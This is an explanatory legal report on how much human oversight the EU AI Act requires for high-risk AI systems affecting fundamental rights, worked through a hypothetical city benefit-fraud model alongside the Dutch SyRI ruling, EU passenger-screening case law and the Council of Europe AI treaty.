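# Proportionate and context-sensitive human oversight of AI that affects fundamental rights

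## What the law requires and what its terms mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system in use and can step in to change or stop what it does. It has become a standard legal safeguard where an AI system helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as "high-risk". The oversight must fit the system's risks, how independently it runs and the circumstances of its use. Because the Act sets no fixed amount, someone has to work out how much oversight each system needs in the place where it is used.

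### Rights, outputs and roles

Fundamental rights are people's basic legal guarantees, above all against public authorities. The EU sets them out in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, and they include respect for private life, the protection of personal data and freedom from discrimination. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her ethnic origin infringes her right to equal treatment, whether a manager or a program screened the applications.

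*Article 3*, the European Commission's official online text of the Act's definitions, lists four kinds of AI output: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, gives everyday cases. A bank's model turns an applicant's income and payment behaviour into a credit score, which is a prediction expressed as a number. A benefits office's model works out whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and how much, and recommends an answer to a case handler. Another model issues the decision on social benefits itself, without a case handler. In practice, a score that nobody ever questions has the same effect as a decision.

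The Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A company that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and an employer that uses it to sort job applications is a deployer. A city that commissions a model for its own offices and runs it under its own name is both a provider and a deployer.

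The Act requires human oversight and other safeguards for high-risk AI systems, which are of two kinds. The first is AI that serves as a safety component in certain products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives the example of robot-assisted surgery. The second is AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring. Point 5(a) of that annex, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke those benefits. Lawmakers included these systems because, according to *Recital 58* of the Act's preamble on the same site, people on benefits typically depend on them and are in a vulnerable position towards the authority that pays.

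Adding human review does not stop an AI system from being high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that flags irregularities in benefit applications for a human case handler, who judges whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission treats the system as high-risk because the flag determines which applications face further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. The law firm Arthur Cox likewise reads the guidelines to mean that human involvement leaves a system's purpose unchanged, and that oversight is a duty that comes with high-risk status. A tool that only translates benefit applications is not high-risk, under an exception for narrow procedural and preparatory tasks. The Commission published the guidelines as a draft on 19 May, so details may change.

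### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The oversight rule is Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, which has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it "effectively" for as long as it is in use. A thorough check before launch does not meet that standard by itself. On any natural reading, a screen that shows the reviewer (the person assigned to oversee the system or check its outputs) only a red flag does not meet it either.

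Human oversight under paragraph 2 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The aim covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, so a provider has to consider, for example, busy clerks who treat a fraud flag as proof of fraud although the instructions describe it as a reason to investigate. It applies in particular to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot release a poor model and rely on reviewers to catch its mistakes.

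Proportionality first appears in paragraph 3, which requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of ..." of the system. The same fraud model could therefore need quite different oversight in two offices if one uses its flags to choose who gets a reminder letter and the other uses them to stop payments. A system may have either or both of two types of measure. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that accepts no decision until the reviewer has opened the case file. The provider can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a daily limit on cases per reviewer. In both cases, the provider identifies the measures before the system goes into service, when it may know the workplace only from a description.

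Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace the idea of proportionate oversight to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body to the Commission. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines tied the choice and intensity of oversight to the application and its risk. They also treated oversight as one control among several, so that intensive testing might make up for limited supervision. The Commission adopted this approach in its 2020 White Paper on AI. Griesel and Matschak argue that the rule leaves little room for minimal oversight because it covers only high-risk systems. They finished their draft in April 2024 and worked from the bill, but their argument also holds for the final text. The word "commensurate" gives a deployer some choice among serious arrangements, but it is a weak justification for nominal oversight.

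Paragraph 4 turns to the reviewers. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system says;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
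- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The second item is an odd requirement for a product, since no provider can guarantee that someone else's employee will be aware. The provider can at most warn people and avoid a design that makes them complacent.

Proportionality applies here too, because reviewers must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". A stop button matters a great deal on a surgical robot but much less for an overnight batch of fraud flags, where leaving the list alone until morning has the same effect. It is hard to see how the qualifier could remove the power to override from someone who reviews benefit cases, though, because that would defeat most of the aim in paragraph 2. Paragraph 4 requires only that reviewers have these abilities, so it can be met even if a reviewer who could override the system never does.

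Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may act on a match only after at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, this check does not apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Proportionality can increase or reduce oversight under paragraph 3, but here it can only reduce it, in fields where a false match can lead to someone being detained. Lawmakers decide whether the check is disproportionate, so a police force cannot exempt itself by declaring the check too burdensome. Elsewhere, the Act still prohibits police who run identification on recorded material from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output.

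### The deployer's duty to find the right people

Article 14 mostly binds providers. The matching duty for deployers is in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires them to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A person can have some of these and lack others. A clerk who has taken every course but needs a manager's signature to reject a flag lacks authority. An experienced caseworker who has that authority but only four minutes per file lacks support. The duty has no proportionality clause, although what counts as "necessary" presumably depends on the stakes.

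The deployer remains free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's measures. This freedom covers headcount, seniority and time per case, which probably affect oversight more than the interface does. In *Better together*, the Leuven legal scholars Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) count among the Act's weaknesses its lack of organisational rules, the way it splits oversight between provider and deployer, and its failure to specify how long oversight should last. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents certain serious risks, and tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them.

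### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, neither article binds anyone yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows the same dates. The legislators' reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

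The Act applies to systems already on the market or in service on the date its requirements take effect for them only if their design changes significantly after that date. For systems intended for public authorities, the European Parliament and Council also set a deadline of 2 August 2030, by which providers and deployers must comply whether or not the design has changed.

In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, issued guidance on systems that automate decisions. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* states that oversight should be "tailored to the specific context" of use and "proportionate to the level of risk" for individuals and society. Processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk needs more formal and fail-safe oversight, while lower-risk processing may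 justify lighter oversight. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions and warned against using it as a formal compliance test, so it does not determine what Article 14 requires. However, it applies the same principle to lower-risk systems that Article 14 does not cover.

The EDPS supervises institutions, which is a different kind of control from human oversight under Article 14, which happens inside the organisation that runs the system. A reviewer looks at outputs and can change what happens to one person. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, checks whether the provider and the deployer have met their duties. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce equal treatment, can obtain documents about a system through that authority, under a power that the 2026 amendments reworked. None of these bodies reviews a system's day-to-day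 outputs. A deployer therefore cannot rely on its regulator to show that someone oversees those outputs, and it must still answer to the regulator however good its reviewers are.

### What oversight is for

Article 14 gives oversight one aim, which is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act does not name human autonomy, people's capacity to determine their own lives, as a purpose of oversight. Corrêa and colleagues report that much of the academic literature justifies oversight as a way to protect autonomy, and the 2019 ethics guidelines made the same connection.

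They focus on fairness and identify three ways a human reviewer can contribute to it. A reviewer may catch errors and bias. A reviewer can also be held responsible for the result, which software cannot be because it has no legal personality. Finally, a reviewer can show empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a failing student, learns that the student has a disability or cares for siblings at home, and extends the deadlines, where a rigid standard would have penalised the student for those circumstances.

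Only the first of these has a firm basis in Article 14, through the right to non-discrimination. The Act contains no liability regime, and its binding provisions do not define fairness. Corrêa and colleagues list well-known objections even to error-catching: reviewers rely too much on the system, have too little time, or know too little to challenge it.

Paragraph 2's narrower aim of reducing risk is harder to achieve than accountability. A reviewer's signature provides some accountability, because it gives the public somebody to blame, but it doesn't reduce risk. Oversight meets that aim only if the reviewers' presence sometimes changes an outcome for the better.

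### Proportionate use and commensurate oversight

Proportionality has two meanings in this field, and people confuse them. Proportionate use concerns whether to use AI for a purpose at all. The human rights test for it requires a legitimate aim, suitable means, no milder alternative and a fair balance. Commensurate oversight concerns how much human control a system needs once it is in use. Meeting one requirement does not satisfy the other. Suppose an authority feeds medical records into a fraud model when a routine comparison with payroll data would find the same overpayments. The use fails the test because a milder alternative exists, even if three reviewers check each case. A fully justified model with one exhausted reviewer fails because its oversight is inadequate. The EDPS makes a similar distinction between oversight and quality. It considers a system's design deficient if the system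 needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and says such a system should stay out of production until the risks are addressed.

### A city that looks for benefit fraud

A hypothetical city pays benefits to 40,000 people. Of these, 800 (2%) have an irregularity in their case, caused by fraud or by an honest mistake such as an unreported change in working hours. The city bought a model from a software company, so the company is the provider and the city is the deployer. Each year the model flags 2,000 recipients for possible fraud. A flag alone does not affect the payment, but if a reviewer upholds it, the city suspends the benefit while it investigates.

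| | Irregularity | No irregularity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 1,520 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 320 | 37,680 | 38,000 |
| Total | 800 | 39,200 | 40,000 |

The model is high-risk under point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers reducing and revoking benefits as well as granting them. If the city puts it into service before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly, the city has until 2 August 2030 to meet Articles 14 and 26.

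A flag is right 24% of the time (480 out of 2,000), twelve times the rate of irregularities among all recipients, which is why the city finds the model useful. The model also misses 320 of the 800 irregular cases. Its seller could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95.4% (38,160 of 40,000 people classified correctly), but accuracy is the wrong measure here because a model that never flagged anyone would reach 98%. The reviewers handle the flagged cases, in the top row of the table, where wrong flags outnumber right ones by more than three to one. If they uphold every flag, the city will suspend the benefits of 1,520 people a year who have no irregularity.

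## Deciding whether the use is proportionate at all

A deployer should decide whether using an AI system is proportionate before planning who will oversee it, because oversight can reduce the system's harm but cannot justify using it. A reviewer checking fraud flags decides whether each flag is right, but not whether the city should have combined tax, housing and medical records to produce them. By the time she sees a file, the city has already processed the records of all 40,000 recipients.

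Under EU law, passing personal data to a public authority in itself interferes with privacy and data protection, whatever the authority later does with the data and whether or not anyone is inconvenienced. The Court of Justice of the European Union repeated this settled rule in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a judgment on the screening of airline passengers.

### The test in the Charter and the Convention

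An interference can still be lawful. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter sets the conditions, which the judges in the passenger case took one at a time:

1. A law must provide for the limitation and must itself define how far it reaches, though its terms may be open enough to cover changing circumstances.
2. The limitation must respect the essence of the right. Passenger screening did so, in the Court's view, partly because the data covered only some aspects of a person's life, mainly air travel, and the law prohibited the use of sensitive data such as health or religion.
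3. The limitation must serve a legitimate aim, which can be an objective of general interest that the EU recognises or the protection of other people's rights.
4. It must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim.
5. It must be necessary. For personal data the standard is strict necessity, so a measure fails if a milder one would do the job. The law must also contain clear rules and minimum safeguards, which matter all the more when machines do the processing.
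6. It must strike a fair balance, in which the importance of the aim matches the seriousness of the interference.

A measure that fails any one condition is unlawful, even if it meets all the others. The more serious the interference, the more important its aim must be. According to the Court, fighting serious crime can justify a serious interference with privacy, but fighting crime in general can justify only interferences that are not serious.

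The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has its own version of this test in the European Convention on Human Rights. Its *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the test for officials. An interference with a right such as privacy must have a basis in law that people can find and understand, and that lets them foresee how the authorities may restrict their rights. The interference must also pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society", meaning it must meet a pressing social need, be proportionate to the aim and use the least restrictive means. The test has no separate step for the essence of a right, but otherwise it covers much the same ground as the Charter's. Some rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no balancing under either the Convention or the Charter.

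The Convention leaves national authorities some latitude, known as the margin of appreciation. It is fairly wide in welfare policy, where the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg generally accepts a government's choice unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation". It is narrower when a government treats people differently because of race, sex, nationality or disability, which a fraud model can do without anyone intending it. The court has ruled on facial recognition but has said little about AI in general, so examples of the proportionality test applied to a risk model have to come from other courts.

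### SyRI, a welfare-fraud system that failed on balance

The closest precedent for the city is the Dutch system SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), which let public bodies pool their records to find people who might be breaking benefit, tax or labour law. The legislation allowed seventeen categories of data, including work, housing, education, debts, benefits and health insurance. A foundation that handled data exchange for municipalities replaced names with codes and ran the records against a risk model, which gave points for each indicator of fraud. When a person's total passed a threshold, the foundation restored their identity and sent the file to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided whether the person deserved investigation. If so, the ministry issued a "risk report" and could keep it on a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person.

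A coalition of civil society groups, joined by the trade union federation FNV, sued the state, leading to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The state won the early steps of the court's analysis. Both sides agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The court also accepted that there was a pressing social need, citing the state's uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants proposed stricter checks when people apply as a milder measure, but the court found that they had offered too few facts to show that such checks would make SyRI unnecessary. The court also did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked, although the claimants argued that its projects had produced nothing.

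The legislation failed the fair balance test, largely because of secrecy. The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. It described the model as a simple decision tree, but the judges could not check this. People with a risk report against them could hardly defend themselves, since they did not know that it existed or what had triggered it. The state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would make biased links to poverty or an immigrant background. The court also objected that each participating body judged for itself whether its own data were necessary, and that no independent body reviewed the combined data beforehand.

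SyRI had a human in the loop, so no output took effect until a person acted on it. The inspectorate's analysts checked for people whom the model had wrongly flagged or wrongly passed over. The Hague District Court considered this insufficient to make the system's use proportionate, because the way the analysts made the final selection was also secret, the people concerned never learned of it, and the data protection authority exercised only general supervision afterwards.

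The Council of Europe draws a similar lesson from a separate case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which civil servants reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores by hand. They did not know why the system had given an application a high score, and they tended to fall back on ethnic stereotypes, so they may have added bias of their own.

The Hague ruling is a limited precedent. It comes from a court of first instance, and it contains no error rates because it concerned legislation rather than the accuracy of a model. The judges stated that risk profiles do not in themselves breach the Convention. They distinguished the case from earlier Dutch cases in which authorities had compared limited data using objectively justified profiles. A city with a narrow, documented model is therefore in a better position than the Dutch state was.

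### Passenger screening, which survived with conditions

Accuracy did come up in the case on airline passenger data. Under an EU directive on passenger name records, airlines send a national passenger information unit the booking data of everyone who flies between the EU and other countries. The unit's computers check the data against databases and against pre-determined criteria that might indicate terrorism or serious crime. Staff review each match individually and pass only those they confirm to the police or other authorities. The Belgian group Ligue des droits humains challenged the national law implementing the directive, and the Belgian constitutional court asked whether the directive itself was valid.

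The Court of Justice of the European Union called the interference "undeniably serious" because the surveillance was continuous, untargeted and systematic. It also noted that in 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated processing were wrong matches. At most 17% were therefore correct, compared with 24% for the city's model. The Court still found the system suitable because it had identified some passengers who did present a risk. But given the number of false matches, it held that suitability "essentially depends on" human verification that works properly.

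This complicates the rule that oversight cannot justify a use. Review cannot justify a system that has no legitimate aim or that a milder measure could replace. But when a system is wrong as often as this one, effective review is one of the conditions for using it lawfully. A deployer that relies on its reviewers at this stage must be able to show that they catch the errors. The Court never said at what point false positives make a system disproportionate (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

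The Court upheld the screening only on a narrow reading of the directive. Among other limits, it required that:

- states use the system only against terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel;
- states extend it to all flights within the EU only while they face a genuine terrorist threat, for a limited period and subject to independent review, and otherwise only to selected routes, travel patterns or airports;
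- the criteria cover circumstances that speak for a passenger as well as against, and staff revise them regularly to reduce false matches;
- reviewers work from clear, objective criteria, keep records, and look for discrimination as well as mistakes;
- authorities give the result of the human review preference over the automated result where the two conflict.

The Court also held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. This holding interprets one directive, so it does not ban machine learning in public administration, and it arguably does not cover a model that engineers train once and then freeze. The Court's further reasons also apply in other fields. If nobody can tell why a program produced a match, individual review may become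 pointless, and the person affected may be unable to challenge the result in court.

### The city's model under the test

The city needs a law that authorises it to compare these records for this purpose. Paying benefits correctly is a legitimate aim, as the Dutch case confirms. The city can easily show suitability with its own numbers, provided that its reviewers recognise which flags are correct.

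| Method | People checked | Irregularities among them | People checked who have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 2,000 | about 40 | about 1,960 |
| The model | 2,000 | 480 | 1,520 |
| Random selection on a larger scale | 24,000 | about 480 | about 23,520 |

For the same number of checks, those guided by the model find far more irregularities and bother fewer people without cause than random checks do. To find 480 cases through random checks, the city would have to check 24,000 recipients, more than half of everyone on benefits.

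Necessity is harder, because random checks are not the only alternative. The city could write to all 40,000 recipients, show them the data it holds and ask them to correct anything out of date, without profiling or accusing anyone. This would match the model if 480 of the 800 people with an irregularity (60%) corrected their records. People who made honest mistakes might well do so at that rate, but people committing deliberate fraud almost certainly would not. Before buying anything, the city can get a rough estimate by sending the letter to 4,000 randomly chosen recipients. About 80 of them will have an irregularity, so 48 genuine corrections would match the model.

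Even a less successful letter would change the case for the model. If it eliminated half of the irregularities, evenly across flagged and unflagged people, the model would find 240 cases instead of 480 and still produce 1,520 wrong flags. There would then be more than six wrong flags for every right one, instead of about three. But the remaining cases would probably include a larger share of deliberate fraud, which gives the aim more weight. It therefore makes sense to send the letter first and then ask whether the model is necessary for the remaining irregularities.

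The balance depends mostly on what happens to the 1,520 people wrongly flagged. If a reviewer reads the file and closes it, the interference is modest. But under the city's present plan, if a reviewer upholds a flag, the city stops the payment during the investigation. If reviewers uphold only one in ten of these wrong flags, 152 people a year lose money they may need for rent. The passenger system had a worse error rate, but it aimed to stop terrorism and serious crime. Benefit irregularities are mostly far less grave, so on the EU court's scale they justify only a lighter interference. The comparison is inexact, since the city is administering benefits and the passenger units are helping the police, but it weighs against automatic suspension. Continuing to pay during the investigation, except where the evidence is already strong, would interfere less and would cost the city only whatever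 it later fails to recover.

Two facts missing from the table could still make using the model disproportionate: who the 1,520 people are, and whether the city can explain the flags. Random checks spread the burden evenly, but a model can concentrate it on single parents or people born abroad. If the city's contract with the software company keeps the indicators secret, the city is in much the same position as the Dutch state was with SyRI.

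On these figures, the city could probably justify a model that uses a narrow set of data, comes after the letter, and leads to questions rather than suspensions. The current plan, which stops payments before anyone has investigated, looks disproportionate, and adding reviewers would not be the obvious fix.

### Whether a right can be treated as a risk

The AI Act instead protects rights by attaching duties to classes of risk. In *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, written while the Act was still a proposal, Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues (2021) argued that this misunderstands what a right is. In their view, fundamental rights are more than interests to weigh against economic benefit, and anyone who interferes with one must have a narrow and legitimate purpose, show that the interference is necessary and proportionate, and satisfy an independent body such as a court.

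They found none of this in the proposal's procedures. A provider could identify risks to rights, reduce them to a level it considered acceptable, certify its own system and put it on the market without any independent check on whether the remaining interference was justified. In their view, the proposal treated AI systems like consumer products and turned a legal judgement into a technical procedure.

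The Commission had defended the proposal as balanced and limited to the minimum requirements needed to address the risks. The case for graded duties is largely practical. Inspectors, auditors and reviewers have limited time, and the law should direct it to the systems that can do the most harm. On this view, graded duties add to the rights test without changing it, so a use that breaches the Charter remains unlawful whatever its risk class. Recital 63 of the final Act supports this reading, stating that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU law.

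Part of the disagreement comes from the word "violation". A violation is an interference that has already failed the test, so by definition no benefit can make up for it, and the critics are right that scoring it changes nothing. But when an interference has not yet been tested, its seriousness matters. The Court of Justice of the European Union measures how serious an interference is before deciding whether the aim can justify it, so rights law already includes some kind of grading. Smuha and colleagues do not reject grading altogether either. They welcomed the proposal's finer tiers compared with earlier plans, but complained that the categories were still too blunt.

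Their remaining objection, which is a strong one, concerns who does the weighing and who has to prove what. A court asks the state to justify an interference, while a risk procedure lets the organisation that wants the system decide when the risk is low enough. The final Act addresses some of their criticisms, for instance by letting people complain to the authorities and by requiring some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before use. But it does not require an independent body to approve the use of a benefit-fraud model in advance. A busy office can easily complete every duty for a high-risk system without asking whether it should be using one. The simplest protection is to record a separate, reasoned answer to the proportionality question before anyone fills in a risk score.

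### Whether human rights law requires human oversight

If a use passes the test, the next question is whether human rights law itself requires human oversight or whether only legislation such as the AI Act does. The natural place to look is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first international treaty on AI and human rights. In *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, the international lawyer Amoroso (2025) traced how an explicit right to human review disappeared from the treaty.

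A preparatory committee recommended in December 2021 that the treaty include a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions that an AI system takes or informs. The first draft, of June 2022, contained this right. It also gave people a right to know that they were dealing with an AI system and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human instead. Both provisions were still there in January 2023, but the right to review had been removed by July and the option of dealing with a human by December. Only a bracketed reference to the importance of human review remained, and the negotiators deleted it in the final round.

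The negotiators met behind closed doors, so the record does not show why they deleted human review. Amoroso cites press reports that the United States opposed binding language on human involvement, and critics who saw the change as a concession to attract signatures from outside Europe. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called for an explicit safeguard in March 2024, and its Parliamentary Assembly unanimously asked in April for human review to be restored, but neither succeeded. Article 15 of the treaty now requires "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects human rights, but does not name any.

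Human oversight remains in paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report, the commentary that accompanies the treaty. Where an AI system takes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, effective guarantees "should, for instance, include human oversight", including human review before or after the decision. The paragraph adds that reviewers should have the necessary competence, training and authority, and that systems should respond to their human operator. The paragraph's legal force is weak. The report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, although governments' own experts helped to write it, which would normally give it considerable weight. The words "should" and "for instance" also do not express an obligation. Amoroso concludes that the report can help to clarify Article 15 but cannot create a duty.

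He then looks for the duty elsewhere, in the "positive obligations" that require states to protect people's rights actively as well as refrain from infringing them. His argument has four premises:

1. States must adopt effective rules to minimise foreseeable risks to human rights.
2. AI systems that take or inform decisions about people pose such a risk, because they misread context, invent information and are open to manipulation, sometimes in ways that even their developers cannot explain.
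3. A human in the decision process can prevent most of these failures or limit the damage, because people make different mistakes from machines and understand what a decision means.
4. No technical safeguard, such as a system that checks itself, can do this instead.

If all four hold, human oversight is the only adequate protection, and states must require it.

The duty to minimise foreseeable risks is well established, although the courts developed it for dangerous industries and environmental hazards. The Council of Europe tells governments that they may have to assess the risks of AI systems and act on them. AI systems clearly make mistakes that affect people's rights. The claim that humans catch most of these mistakes is weaker, since plenty of evidence shows that reviewers miss errors, and review by civil servants failed badly in the childcare benefits scandal.

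The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing can replace human judgement. States can generally choose how to meet a positive obligation, so a particular safeguard becomes compulsory only if the alternatives are inadequate. Amoroso bases the claim on a "semantic gap", meaning that AI systems detect statistical patterns without grasping what their inputs and outputs mean. He limits the claim to the present and the foreseeable future.

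It already looks doubtful as a claim about catching errors. The strongest models of late 2026 have solved research problems that specialists had worked on for decades without success, and they can work unaided on tasks that would take a professional a full day. A second model of this kind could check a fraud flag against the benefit file, find that the recipient had reported her new hours in March, and explain why the flag is wrong. The recipient needs the mistake to be caught, whether or not the model understands the file in some deeper sense.

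Human reviewers are still useful when a second AI model could check the first, because two models trained on similar data may share the same blind spots, and a document doctored to fool one may fool the other. A model that performs well on difficult problems may also be inconsistent across thousands of ordinary files. A person with time, information and authority provides a different kind of check. These weaknesses are matters of degree, so they do not show that human judgement is irreplaceable everywhere. A deployer can test how much they matter by giving reviewers and a second model the same flagged cases with known answers.

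The claim is stronger when it is about responsibility, because a model cannot bear responsibility no matter how accurate it is. But the argument from positive obligations treats oversight as a way to reduce risk, and an official could be fully answerable for a system's decisions without reviewing any individual decision.

The passenger case is the best judicial support for a duty of human review. The Court of Justice of the European Union insisted that authorities may not rely on automated processing alone to make a decision that significantly affects a passenger, and linked this to the need to strengthen fundamental rights as technology develops. But the Court was applying a directive that already required individual review, so the ruling does not establish a general right to it.

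In the EU, Article 14 will require human oversight of high-risk systems once it applies. Elsewhere, and for other systems, the positive obligation is to protect people effectively, and human oversight is currently the most defensible way to do that. A government that relied on automated checks alone would have to show that they protect people at least as well, and the Strasbourg court has not yet decided how much proof it would require.

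## Grading the risk, the autonomy and the context

Once a deployer has decided that a use is justified, it has to work out how much oversight the system needs. Article 14(3) of the AI Act names the factors (the risks, the level of autonomy and the context of use) but gives no scale for any of them. The practical approach is to turn each factor into questions that someone can answer by looking up a fact. People who disagree about whether a risk is "moderate" will agree more easily on how many days a family would go without money, or on what happens to a case while the reviewer is on holiday.

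### Grade the system before adding the reviewers

A deployer should first grade the system as if nobody were checking its outputs, and then choose the oversight. Otherwise, the reasoning becomes circular. A city might assume that its reviewers will catch the model's wrong flags, conclude that the model is low-risk, and for that reason assign only one part-time reviewer.

If reviewers upheld one in ten of the model's 1,520 wrong flags, 152 people a year would lose their benefits. A city that grades the risk on those 152 is counting on oversight it has not yet designed. It should use the full 1,520 and treat protecting the other 1,368 as the task of oversight. The city can, however, give the system credit for cleaner data or a better-tested model, because Article 14 directs oversight at the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied.

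The European Commission follows the same order in its draft classification guidelines, which disregard human review because a system's class depends on its intended purpose. That is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act does exempt some Annex III systems through what the Commission calls a filter, which covers four kinds of task:

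- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improving the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant legal provisions.

The human role can help show that a task is narrow or preparatory, but a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring a person to look at its output. The filter is also unavailable to any system that profiles people, such as the city's model. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's economic situation, reliability or behaviour.

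The draft does not always follow its own principle. It exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. But a summary that omits a diagnosis can cause a claim to fail, just as a low score can, and a busy case handler may read only the summary. The draft is more convincing about a tool that summarises an interview with an applicant. That exemption requires the case handler to have been at the interview, so she can compare the summary with what she heard.

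The guidelines will not be binding even when they are final, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the consultation on the draft was due to close on 23 July. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026, so a deployer that relies on one of the examples should note which version it used.

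### Risk

The first part of risk, the probability of harm, has to be stated as a share of a specific group. In a year, the model wrongly flags 3.9% of the 39,200 recipients with no irregularity, and 76% of the 2,000 people it flags have no irregularity. A reviewer needs the 76% to judge how sceptical to be of a flag. The 3.9% is more useful for grading, because it is the chance that a recipient with no irregularity will be flagged.

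Over five years, about 18% of these people would be wrongly flagged at least once if each year's flags were independent of the last. In practice, the model would probably flag many of the same people again because their circumstances change slowly, so fewer people would be affected, but some of them would face an investigation every year.

Severity is harder to define. For harm to rights, it includes how grave the harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

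| Part of severity | Question for the city | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | What does a person lose, and for how many days? | Payment records and the length of past investigations |
| Reversibility | What damage remains after the city pays the money back? | Complaints, rent arrears and debt-advice records |
| Number affected | How many people a year would suffer the harm if nobody checked? | A test of the model on past cases (here 1,520) |
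| Vulnerability | How many of them have no savings, a disability or small children? | Benefit files or a sample survey |

A risk of grave harm should not be graded low just because it would affect few people. If a stopped payment leads to an eviction, a later back payment doesn't give the family its home back, and the loss is no smaller for that family if no one else was evicted. A sensible rule is that any credible harm that is both grave and hard to reverse sets a minimum grade, whatever the other answers are. Under that rule, the city's current plan starts with a high grade because it stops money that people may need for rent.

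### Autonomy

The test for autonomy is what happens to a person if nobody at the organisation acts. Suppose all the city's reviewers are ill for two weeks. Under the current plan, flags would go unanswered and payments would continue, so the model formally has little autonomy. If the software stopped a payment whenever a flag went unanswered for ten days, the same model would be highly autonomous, even with no change in its accuracy.

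The city grades autonomy separately from risk. It grades risk by assuming that its staff act on every flag, and autonomy by looking at what the software does when staff take no action.

The formal default can understate how much a system decides. If reviewers uphold nearly every flag within a minute, the staff are just passing on the model's decisions. Grading is more accurate when it considers whether the system can write directly to the payment system, how many steps it takes before a person sees the result, whether it changes after launch, and how many outputs each reviewer handles. The city's 2,000 flags a year come to about eight per working day, which leaves enough time to review each one properly.

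Inaction also affects the people a system passes over. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a backlog project describe a tool that prioritises employment insurance claims for recalculation when this is more likely to change the claimant's benefit. Officers may handle every claim at the top of the list with care while claimants near the bottom wait without any officer having to decide that they should. Nobody looks at the 38,000 people the city's model leaves unflagged either, though for them this means that nobody bothers them.

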